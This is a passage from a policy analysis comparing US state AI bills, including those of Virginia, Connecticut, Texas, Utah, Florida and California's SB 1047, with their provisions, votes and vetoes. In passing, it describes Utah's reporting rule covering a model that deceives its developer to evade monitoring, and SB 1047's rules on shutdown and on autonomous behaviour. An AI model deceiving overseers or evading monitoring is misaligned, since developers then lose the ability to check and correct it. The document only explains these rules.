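In the earlier example, a retail chain scores job applicants and rejects everyone below 60. If the software sends the rejections automatically, the score is the principal basis for them. If a recruiter looks at each score and clicks "reject", a court could read the definition to mean that any human review exempts the tool, or that a recruiter who approves every rejection without thinking has not given it meaningful consideration, so the duties still apply. The bill also covered only systems "specifically intended" to make such decisions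 autonomously or be a substantial factor in them, so a vendor could have marketed its product as an aid to recruiters and argued that it was never high-risk.

The bill also had a drafting flaw that affected hiring, its best-known use case. It listed access to employment among its consequential decisions, but protected only "consumers", a term that excluded anyone acting in an employment context. The law firm Ogletree Deakins discusses a strict reading under which the bill might not have protected job applicants at all. A court could have avoided that result, because the bill also required a broad reading of its protections and a narrow reading of its exemptions.

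Unlike Colorado's law, the bill also did not require developers to summarise their training data or post a public statement, and neither they nor deployers had to report newly discovered discrimination to the attorney general. It removed access to government services from the list of covered decisions but added parole and marital status. It exempted regulated insurers, much of health care and anyone providing telehealth services, and it treated banks as compliant if they already followed official guidance on such systems. The maximum fine was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the violation was wilful, compared with $20,000 in Colorado.

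The bill was more demanding than Colorado's act in two respects. It required developers of high-risk generative systems to make synthetic images, audio and video detectable. It also had no exemption for small businesses, as Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* (2025) points out, whereas Colorado's act exempted many small deployers from its most expensive duties.

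### The votes and the veto

The House passed the bill 51 to 47 on 4 February 2025. The Senate passed an amended version 21 to 19 on 19 February, and the House accepted the changes 52 to 46 the next day, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) describes the vote as following party lines, with Democrats in favour.

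Maldonado's concessions won a few business supporters. Representatives of Verizon and the state's broadband association told a Senate committee they backed the amended bill, according to Andrews in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. Most of the technology industry stayed opposed, and the concessions lost the bill support among those who wanted stronger protections. In a letter from EPIC, a privacy advocacy organisation (*VA letter on HB 2094*, 2025), consumer privacy groups told senators they opposed the bill unless it was amended, because it would leave Virginians without meaningful protection. EPIC later said it was pleased by the veto.

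Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March. In his veto message (Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers. He called the bill's framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry and "especially onerous" for small firms without large legal departments. He also predicted that the bill would cause Virginia to lose jobs, investment and access to new technology.

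The argument from existing law is correct about what counts as discrimination, since HB 2094, like Colorado's act, covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. The bill preserved people's existing rights to sue and added precautions and notices. Notices matter because a rejected applicant can hardly bring a discrimination claim about a score they do not know exists. The bill also tried to avoid duplication by accepting impact assessments done under other laws and accommodating industries that already had a regulator.

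Youngkin's objection about small firms was stronger. A five-person company using a covered system would have needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment. Several provisions would have reduced this burden without exempting small firms. One assessment could cover a group of similar systems, and the attorney general could give a company 45 days to fix a violation. Companies that followed the latest version of a recognised risk framework would also have been presumed to comply with related requirements. This partly answers the objection that the bill was too rigid, because those frameworks change as the technology does.

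The veto message gave no estimate of the total cost. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, estimated that compliance would cost Virginia's AI companies $290 million, according to CIO Dive. Any such estimate depends heavily on how many systems would have met the "principal basis" test, which a company could often have avoided by having a person review the output.

The prediction about lost business is harder to reconcile with the bill's text. HB 2094 applied to anyone doing business in Virginia whose system was available or in use there. A start-up that moved to North Carolina would have had the same obligations unless it gave up its Virginian customers, so the more plausible danger was that some products would not be sold in Virginia. The bill might still have hurt the state's reputation among investors, but the message offered no evidence that it would.

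Andrews (2025) notes in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments. An exemption for small firms would have met his most specific objection. He did not propose one, which suggests that he objected to the whole approach. Maldonado had offered to keep negotiating before the law took effect if he signed the bill.

Maldonado responded to the veto by saying the bill would have ensured that AI "could not be used to discriminate" in housing, health care, education and other fields. This overstated the bill, which required only reasonable care and exempted much of health care. She also compared AI with social media, which legislators had left alone for too long, and promised to try again. An override required two-thirds of both chambers, and the bill had barely won a majority in either. The House sustained the veto on 2 April.

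### Connecticut's SB 2 in 2024 and 2025

In Connecticut, Democrats controlled both legislative chambers and the governor's office. Maroney's 2024 bill, SB 2, took the approach that Colorado adopted, placing duties on the developers and deployers of systems used in important decisions. The Senate passed it on a party-line vote, but it died in the House because Governor Ned Lamont had threatened to veto it.

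The 2025 bill had the same number and much of the same content. According to IAPP, the bill as introduced went well beyond Colorado's act, combining rules on automated decisions with wider transparency requirements. Maroney spent much of 14 May negotiating changes, and late that night the Senate passed a narrower version 32 to 4, with Republican support. Craven (2025) reports in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* that supporters had removed the most controversial sections. *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2025) summarised the remaining provisions as transparency and accountability, training for workers, and a ban on non-consensual intimate images.

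Lamont seemed more open to this version the next morning, according to Government Technology, but he and the House speaker, Matt Ritter, said they needed to review the late changes. Legislative staff had estimated that the bill would cost the state at least $3 million in the next budget year. Lamont had long worried that regulation would drive technology start-ups out of Connecticut. CT Mirror (2025) reports that he again threatened a veto and that the House did not take up the bill. The legislature passed the ban on intimate deepfakes and the education funding separately.

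Lamont's veto threat was enough to stop the Connecticut bill because the House could avoid a conflict with him by not scheduling a vote. The bill's 32 votes in the Senate were well above the 24 needed for an override, but whether the House had a similar majority is unknown. Lamont never had to justify a veto in writing, so his objections are harder to check against the bill than Youngkin's.

Lamont did not resist every duty to assess AI. In the same session Connecticut enacted SB 1295, which added impact assessments for profiling to the state's privacy law. Gluck and colleagues note that high-risk rules advanced in 2025 only through rule-making or, as here, changes to existing laws. Maroney had written the state's original privacy act, which gave him a statute to amend. Part of what the AI bill had sought therefore became law with much less opposition.

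### What Connecticut enacted in 2026

In 2026 Maroney and Lamont reached a deal, and the House finally held a vote. Senate Bill 5 passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to CT Mirror (2026), and Lamont signed it in May. International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* describes a 67-page bill that merged several proposals.

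By then the AI bill had lost its general duty of reasonable care and its requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) describes the law's rules on automated decisions as covering only employment. An employer must disclose when such a system plays a prominent part in a decision, and the law confirms that anti-discrimination statutes apply. The retail chain would have to tell applicants about its scoring tool, but SB 5 would not require it to check whether the tool marked down older applicants, although the separate privacy law might.

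SB 5 is stricter in other areas. It restricts minors' use of AI companions and lets parents sue for damages if a provider breaks those rules, whereas HB 2094 expressly ruled out a private right of action. Developers of frontier models must let employees report risks anonymously and must regularly update company leaders on the response. This is a limited safety duty because the reports stay inside the company. It applies to a handful of the largest developers, although Connecticut's three years of debate had been about discrimination by ordinary business software.

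### How much party explains

Party politics explains much of what happened in Virginia, but much less of what happened in Connecticut. Virginia's Democrats narrowly passed the bill, and Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it two months after President Trump had returned to office promising less regulation of AI. In Connecticut, Lamont was a Democrat, like Maroney. Republican votes for the narrower bill did not change his mind, and his main concern was close to Youngkin's. Jared Polis, also a Democrat, had expressed similar fears about innovation when he signed Colorado's act.

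The governor's party affected how each bill failed more than it affected the governor's objections. Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094. Lamont, a Democrat, kept negotiating with a senator whose support he needed on other matters, and eventually signed a law that left out the duties he had resisted.

Virginia elected a Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, in November 2025, which might have shown whether Youngkin had been the only obstacle. Maldonado planned to reintroduce a scaled-back version of HB 2094, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia lawmaker reveals plan to regulate AI in healthcare*. But in December Trump threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, which put more than $800 million at risk in Virginia. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) attributes the failure of several AI bills in the 2026 session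 to that threat. A spokesperson for Spanberger told the public broadcaster WHRO (2026) that her office wanted AI legislation to account for the risk to broadband funding and serve her goal of making Virginia the best state for business.

Connecticut passed SB 5 despite the threat from the same federal order. Virginia's legislature settled for smaller measures. One of them required a state commission to study whether independent organisations could credibly check AI systems for risks of injury and property damage, and to report by 1 November 2026, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly hot topic bills end 2026 Virginia legislative session* (2026).

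## Texas, Utah and Florida: bills in Republican-led states

Republicans control the legislature and governor's office in Texas, Utah and Florida, and a Republican in each state has proposed broad rules for private AI companies. Texas enacted its bill in 2025 after removing almost every duty to prevent harm. In 2026 the Utah House set aside a frontier developer bill that the White House opposed, and the speaker of the Florida House twice refused to take up a bill that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted.

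### Texas: from duties to bans

Giovanni Capriglione, the Texas Republican on the steering committee of the lawmakers' working group, introduced HB 1709 just before Christmas 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins says the bill was modelled on Colorado's act and the EU's AI Act. In March 2025 Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 22 June. The table compares Capriglione's original bill, *H.B. No. 1709*, with the enacted law, *H.B. No. 149*.

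| Provision | HB 1709 (first draft) | HB 149 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems | None |
| Risk policy and impact assessments | Policy before deployment; deployers assess impact every year | None |
| Company finds that its system breaks the rules | Must fix, suspend or withdraw it | No duty to report it |
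| Discrimination | Includes foreseeable, unintended discrimination | Banned only if intended |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government only |
| Individual rights | Notice, explanation and appeal | Notice from government agencies and health-care providers |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
| Time to cure a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fines | $50,000 to $100,000 per uncured violation; up to $200,000 for banned uses | $10,000 to $12,000 per curable violation; $80,000 to $200,000 if incurable |
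| State AI council | Could adopt rules | Cannot issue binding rules |

HB 1709 was narrower than Colorado's act in one important way, since it counted an AI output as a substantial factor only if the output weighed more heavily in the decision than anything else. The draft was tougher in other respects, such as requiring a developer with reason to believe its system broke the rules to correct the system immediately, and recall it if appropriate.

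Most of HB 149's bans on private companies depend on the company's intent. The law forbids developing or deploying AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Some bans apply only if the prohibited purpose was the sole one. For example, HB 149 bans systems that produce or distribute child sexual abuse images or unlawful deepfakes only if the developer or distributor has the "sole intent" of doing so, so the ban does not cover an image generator with ordinary uses. HB 1709 would have banned any system "capable of producing" such material, which could have covered many general-purpose image generators.

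An intent test requires much less of a developer, as an example from rental housing shows. Suppose a software firm, too large to count as a small business, sells a tool that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100, and a property company rejects everyone below 60. The tool learned from old eviction records, and it gives Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with the same income and payment history. Neither company intended this result or checked for it.

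Under HB 1709, both companies would have had to assess the risk of discrimination before using or selling the tool, so their failure to do so would itself have been a violation. Once they knew of the problem, the software firm would have had to correct or withdraw the tool, and the property company would have had to stop using it and tell the affected applicants.

Under HB 149, neither company has broken the law. Unequal effects alone do not prove intent under the statute, so the attorney general would need further evidence, such as an email showing that the firm chose the eviction data to exclude Black tenants. The firm does not have to test the tool. Rejected applicants could still bring claims under existing housing law, but HB 149 would not have helped them discover the problem.

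The law does give companies some reason to test. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or guidelines from a state agency. An internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised risk standard, such as NIST's. Colorado's similar defence also required the company to cure the violation, but the Texas provision mentions only discovery. These defences fit awkwardly with an intent test, because a company that set out to discriminate would already know it had. They make more sense as remnants of a duty-of-care bill. HB 149 also still presumes that companies have used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires it.

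Both versions included a testing programme, often called a sandbox. Under HB 149, a company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licences it would otherwise need, and the state can waive some other rules. The core bans still apply, as Tech Policy Press points out. Applicants must assess the system's possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and submit a plan for limiting harm. Participants must report every quarter on how they are reducing risks. These requirements are the closest HB 149 comes to imposing safety duties on private companies, but they apply only to companies that volunteer for the programme.

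According to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, pressure from the technology lobby and fellow Republicans led Capriglione to cut back the bill. The guide dates the change to February 2025, soon after President Trump took office with the support of large technology companies. Capriglione refiled the bill on 14 March without many of its main requirements. The explanation is one commentator's reading, but the timing fits, since the Future of Privacy Forum also left the lawmakers' working group in February after attacks from free-market critics.

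Capriglione has defended the shorter bill as good policy. He told the IAPP that "we didn't want to be overburdensome" and that Texas meant to address harm from misuse, whereas Colorado regulated high-risk uses. In an interview for Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026), he argued that banning things people "absolutely do not want" AI to do works better than legislating for what it could theoretically do. He may believe this and may also have needed a shorter bill to win enough votes. It passed the House 146 to 3 and the Senate 31 to 0, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17. Virginia's bill, which kept the duty of care, had passed that state's Senate by two votes.

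Abbott signed HB 149 while Congress was still considering a moratorium on state AI laws. In a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he wrote that the eventual content of federal law was unclear. He instructed agencies to make sure Texas did not lose federal funding if federal law prohibited state enforcement.

### Utah's HB 286

Texas's ban on encouraging self-harm does not cover a chatbot that does so against its maker's wishes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, introduced HB 286 in January 2026 with such a case in mind, that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. Raine's family alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

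The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) went well beyond chatbots for children. The bill applied mainly to large frontier developers, defined as those that exceeded the computing threshold used in California and New York and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. Each would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan similar to the safety frameworks in those states' laws. The plan would have had to cover the company's use of outside assessors, among other things.

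A developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors also needed a child protection plan. The plan covered the risk of a chatbot causing injury, death or severe emotional distress to a child. This requirement applied even if the chatbot ran on a model below the frontier threshold. Before releasing a new model, the developer had to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

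The bill required companies to report a safety incident to the state's AI policy office within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical incident put lives at imminent risk. Reportable incidents included a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happened outside a test and materially increased catastrophic risk. Every three months, companies had to report on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The maximum fine was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

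Utah's HB 286 set no minimum level of safety, because each developer would have chosen its own tests and thresholds. But it did impose safety duties, since the attorney general could have sued a company that did not follow its own plan. The bill would have made Utah the first Republican-led state with a frontier AI law.

A House committee backed the bill unanimously, according to Utah News Dispatch. White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop it and offered no changes that would make it acceptable, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 12 February they put their opposition in writing. The White House's one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

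The memo gave no reasons. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, told KUER that the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not explain them. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that this was the motive, because the White House adviser David Sacks had also pushed to relax controls on selling advanced chips to China. Trump's executive order of December 2025 had made an exception for state laws on child safety, which might have protected the child protection plans but probably not the rules on catastrophic risk.

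The memo may not have killed the bill. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside days after the White House sent the memo. But FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House set it aside on 5 February, a week before the date on the memo. The earlier private conversations could have influenced that decision. The memo probably made it harder to bring the bill back. Melissa McKay, a Utah advocate for the bill, told Axios that the memo had caused enough confusion to doom it. The House never held a final vote, and on 6 March it filed HB 286 with the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

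Utah's leaders did not all accept the White House's position. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, had signed a letter against the federal moratorium with dozens of Utah legislators from both parties, according to FOX 13. This time he said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill. Governor Spencer Cox said regulation should be left to the states, but he distinguished companies developing models in competition with China from those selling "sexualized chatbots to kids", and promised to act against the latter. His remarks supported HB 286's child safety provisions more clearly than its catastrophic risk provisions.

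### Florida's SB 482

DeSantis announced his plan for an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" on 4 December 2025. *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (Florida Governor's Office, 2025) presented it as a way to protect residents' privacy, security and quality of life, alongside limits on data centres. DeSantis advocated state rules more forcefully than several Democratic governors, including Ned Lamont of Connecticut.

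SB 482, the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), was much less demanding than its title suggests. It lists twelve rights but adds that the list creates no new ones. The main enforceable provisions concerned companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a personal relationship with the user. Minors would have needed a parent's consent to open an account. Parents could have read the conversations, limited the hours of use and received alerts if the child talked about self-harm. Platforms would have had to take reasonable measures to keep their chatbots from producing material harmful to minors.

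Two provisions applied across industries. Most bots had to identify themselves as non-human at the start of a conversation and again every hour, and AI companies could not sell users' personal information unless they had removed identifying details. The state could seek up to $50,000 per violation and could allow a company 45 days to fix the problem first. For violations of the companion chatbot rules, a minor could also claim up to $10,000 in damages.

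The technology industry association CCIA (2026) objected in January that the bill's definitions would cover customer-service chats and workplace software. The version the Senate passed excluded both from the companion chatbot rules, although customer-service bots would still have had to give the hourly notice. The bill did not require developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities or discrimination. If Florida had enacted SB 482, the state would have had a disclosure and privacy law with safety duties for one kind of product.

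The Florida Senate passed SB 482 by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March, and the bill died in the House on 13 March (Florida Senate, 2026). DeSantis put AI on the agenda of a special session in April. The Senate passed the bill again on 28 April, by 37 votes to 1 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). It died in a House subcommittee the next day (BillSponsor, *Florida Senate Bill 2*, 2026).

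House Speaker Daniel Perez maintained throughout that AI was a matter for the federal government (WUSF, March 2026). His spokesperson told The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, that states should not interfere with Trump's ability to lead on the issue. In April, Perez also gave the procedural reason that no House member had filed an AI bill before the special session. DeSantis complained that no House Republican had filed one. However, Alex Rizo, a House Republican, had filed a similar bill in the regular session, and it never got out of committee.

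White House officials contacted Perez in February to discourage the bill, but he may have already opposed it, as a source close to the House leadership said in Mitchell (2026), *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*. Perez also had a poor relationship with the governor. Caputo (2026), in *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’*, describes the House under Perez as opposed to most of DeSantis's ideas. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, endorsed Perez in April, too late to explain why he blocked the bill in March.

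### The split among Republicans

Republican-led states have passed many AI laws, mostly on subjects such as deepfakes, biometric data and child safety. Bloomberg Government contrasts these with the broader bills on high-risk systems in Democratic-led states. The contrast is accurate for enacted laws but less so for Republican proposals. Capriglione's first draft would have put a duty of care on developers, and Fiefia's bill covered catastrophic risk.

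The Utah and Florida bills had enough Republican support to pass easily wherever they came to a vote, but neither state's House held a final vote. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that people who occupy a "choke point" in politics are easier to intimidate than legislators as a whole. Connecticut's 2025 bill had stalled in the same way, but the obstacle there was a Democratic governor.

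The White House also intervened in other Republican states. In Missouri, two Republican senators held up a bill by their colleague Joe Nicola that would have made an AI system's owner or operator responsible for the harm it caused. They feared losing almost $90 million in federal broadband money, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. When Nicola called the White House, an official told him that the bill was too broad and its penalties too steep, and he began an eleventh draft. In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager amended his bill on AI developers and chatbots "at the suggestion of the White House", deleting parts of it to concentrate on child safety and transparent reporting.

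This federal pressure does not explain why Republican-led states had so few safety duties at the end of 2025. Capriglione had dropped the duty of care from his proposal by March 2025, nine months before Trump's executive order and almost a year before the Utah memo. The finished law, HB 149, did not conflict with the administration's later position. Capriglione told Bloomberg Government he was not particularly worried about a federal challenge because the law was "well within the intent" of the White House's framework.

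In 2026 some Republicans openly resisted the White House on AI. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in March that they were "deeply concerned" by officials pressing states to abandon AI bills, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Fiefia made AI companies' political spending an issue in his campaign for the state Senate, and in June he defeated the incumbent, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary. Anger over data centres also shaped that day's primaries, according to KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), so his win did not reflect only voters' views of HB 286. Still, he won the nomination despite defying the White House on AI, and in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) he promised to keep working on the issue in the Senate.

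## California's SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

About a year and a half before Utah's House set aside HB 286, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a tougher bill on catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. New Californian laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so most of the bill's duties would have applied throughout 2025 if he had signed it. It would have been the only cross-sector law with safety duties in force in any state at the end of that year.

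Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Three outside organisations formally sponsored it, as California allows: Economic Security California Action, the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, became a developer itself only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts,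 which would have risen only with inflation.

The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The definition excluded harm if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

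Under SB 1047, a laboratory planning to spend $200 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would first have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe how the laboratory would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The laboratory would have had to publish the protocol, though it could have blacked out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public.

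After training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep records that let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. This ban was the strongest provision in the bill because it could have kept a finished model off the market.

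After release, an independent auditor would check the laboratory's compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement to the attorney general. The laboratory would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or autonomous behaviour that made a critical harm more likely.

The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so a company that let people download its weights would not have needed a way to disable their copies. But the bill's duty of care extended to some modified versions made by others. In what appears to be a drafting error, the bill counts a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out the cheap modifications that are easiest to make.

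A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similarly powerful models. A developer that tested much less than its competitors would therefore have been in a weak position.

Only the attorney general could have sued over safety violations. The laboratory in the example would have faced a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of its computing costs ($20 million) for a first violation and 30 per cent ($60 million) for each later one. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order to stop a violation.

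The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it planned to do so. The operator also had to be able to shut off the customer's resources. A first violation carried a penalty of up to $50,000.

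The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state. The protection would have covered warnings about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including models too small for the bill's other duties. Developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

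### How amendments changed the bill

Wiener accepted two main rounds of amendments in the Assembly, the lower house. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that the June round focused the bill on very large models and addressed open-source developers' fear that the shutdown rule would apply to software they had already given away. The August round went further, and Calvin explains its changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the June version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described it, with the final text.

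| Provision | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm; based on development costs other than labour | Only after harm or an imminent threat; based on computing costs |
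| False compliance statements | Perjury | No new criminal offence |
| Deletion of a model | Named as a possible court order | Not named |
| Outside audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026, no certificate |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions; full copy for the attorney general on request |
| Fine-tuning by others | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if it also costs over $10 million |

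The changes to enforcement weakened the bill considerably. A laboratory that skipped its tests would no longer have owed a civil penalty if no harm resulted. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order compliance, but only if the state found out. The change from assurance to care also weakened the bill, since a company can take sensible precautions without being able to guarantee the result. But the August amendments also brought audits forward by two years and opened the protocols and audit reports to the public.

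The concessions did not increase support in the legislature. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Ghaffary (2024) gave the Assembly vote on the evening of 28 August as 41 to 9. The 80-member Assembly needs 41 votes to pass a bill and would have needed 54 to override a veto.

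### Opponents and supporters

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly because it was state legislation. The company argued that weapons risks are a national security matter that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was largely right. OpenAI objected to enforcement by state bodies, but it did not argue that the tests, protocols or audits were unworkable.

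OpenAI's prediction that talent would leave California is hard to assess. A company that left the state but kept its customers there would probably still have been covered, as under Virginia's later bill. OpenAI also suggested that states work on narrower problems such as bias in hiring, but business groups were already objecting to Colorado's new act on that subject.

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop and deploy AI, according to the news site ThePrint. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* describes fierce opposition from venture capitalists and start-ups, who called the bill an overreach for a technology in its infancy. Few start-ups would have met the $100 million threshold, but many build on models that larger companies release openly, and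 the bill might have made those companies more cautious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, which gave Newsom support within his own party for a veto. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she rarely commented on state legislation and had not expected the bill to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). Eight members, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom a week later. The former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

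Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the most detailed criticism, writing again after the August amendments. They argued that the science of testing AI models was too immature to support legal duties, and that the country should instead control the physical materials needed to make weapons. They drew on academic sceptics, including the linguist Emily Bender and researchers who had questioned whether large models gain new abilities suddenly. They also thought the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly and so entrench the largest firms, but they supported its whistleblower protections and public reporting.

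Their point about open release is valid. A company cannot supervise a model once others have downloaded it, so a duty of care that extends to modified copies burdens open developers more than closed ones. Their argument about physical materials is less convincing because it leaves out cyberattacks, which need no laboratory supplies.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, supported the bill. Hinton said it took "a very sensible approach" and that California was a natural place to start (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Elon Musk, whose company xAI would sue over Colorado's act less than two years later, also backed SB 1047. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), former OpenAI staff warned Newsom that companies racing to build more general AI might create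 systems that could help with biological weapons.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, changed its position during the summer. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and he adopted many of its suggestions. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It considered the burden manageable for a company like itself. Its remaining worries included court orders before any harm had occurred, the short deadline for incident reports, and the rules for cloud providers.

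Voluntary commitments left a gap, which helps explain why Anthropic favoured the bill. Several leading developers already had safety protocols, but others had none or described theirs vaguely, and no rule specifically required a company to report its test results honestly. The Assembly committee noted that the required assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do. The dispute was therefore largely about whether the state should be able to hold companies to those claims.

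After the veto, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry", but gave no figures for companies' lobbying spending. Industry pressure probably mattered, but it cannot fully explain the veto, since Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month. Those bills were narrower, and none created a general duty to prevent catastrophic harm.

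### Newsom's reasons and the replies

Newsom (2024) argued in his veto message that a model's cost and the computing used to train it are poor measures of its danger. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Wiener responded that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and not going far enough. The two complaints are compatible, since a size threshold can cover harmless large models while missing dangerous small ones. But covering small models would have placed duties on the start-ups that the bill's critics wanted to protect.

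Later developments partly support Newsom on this point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Newsom commissioned that month, observes that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how a small organisation could build a highly influential model. Developers were also improving results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not measure. The report concludes that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone.

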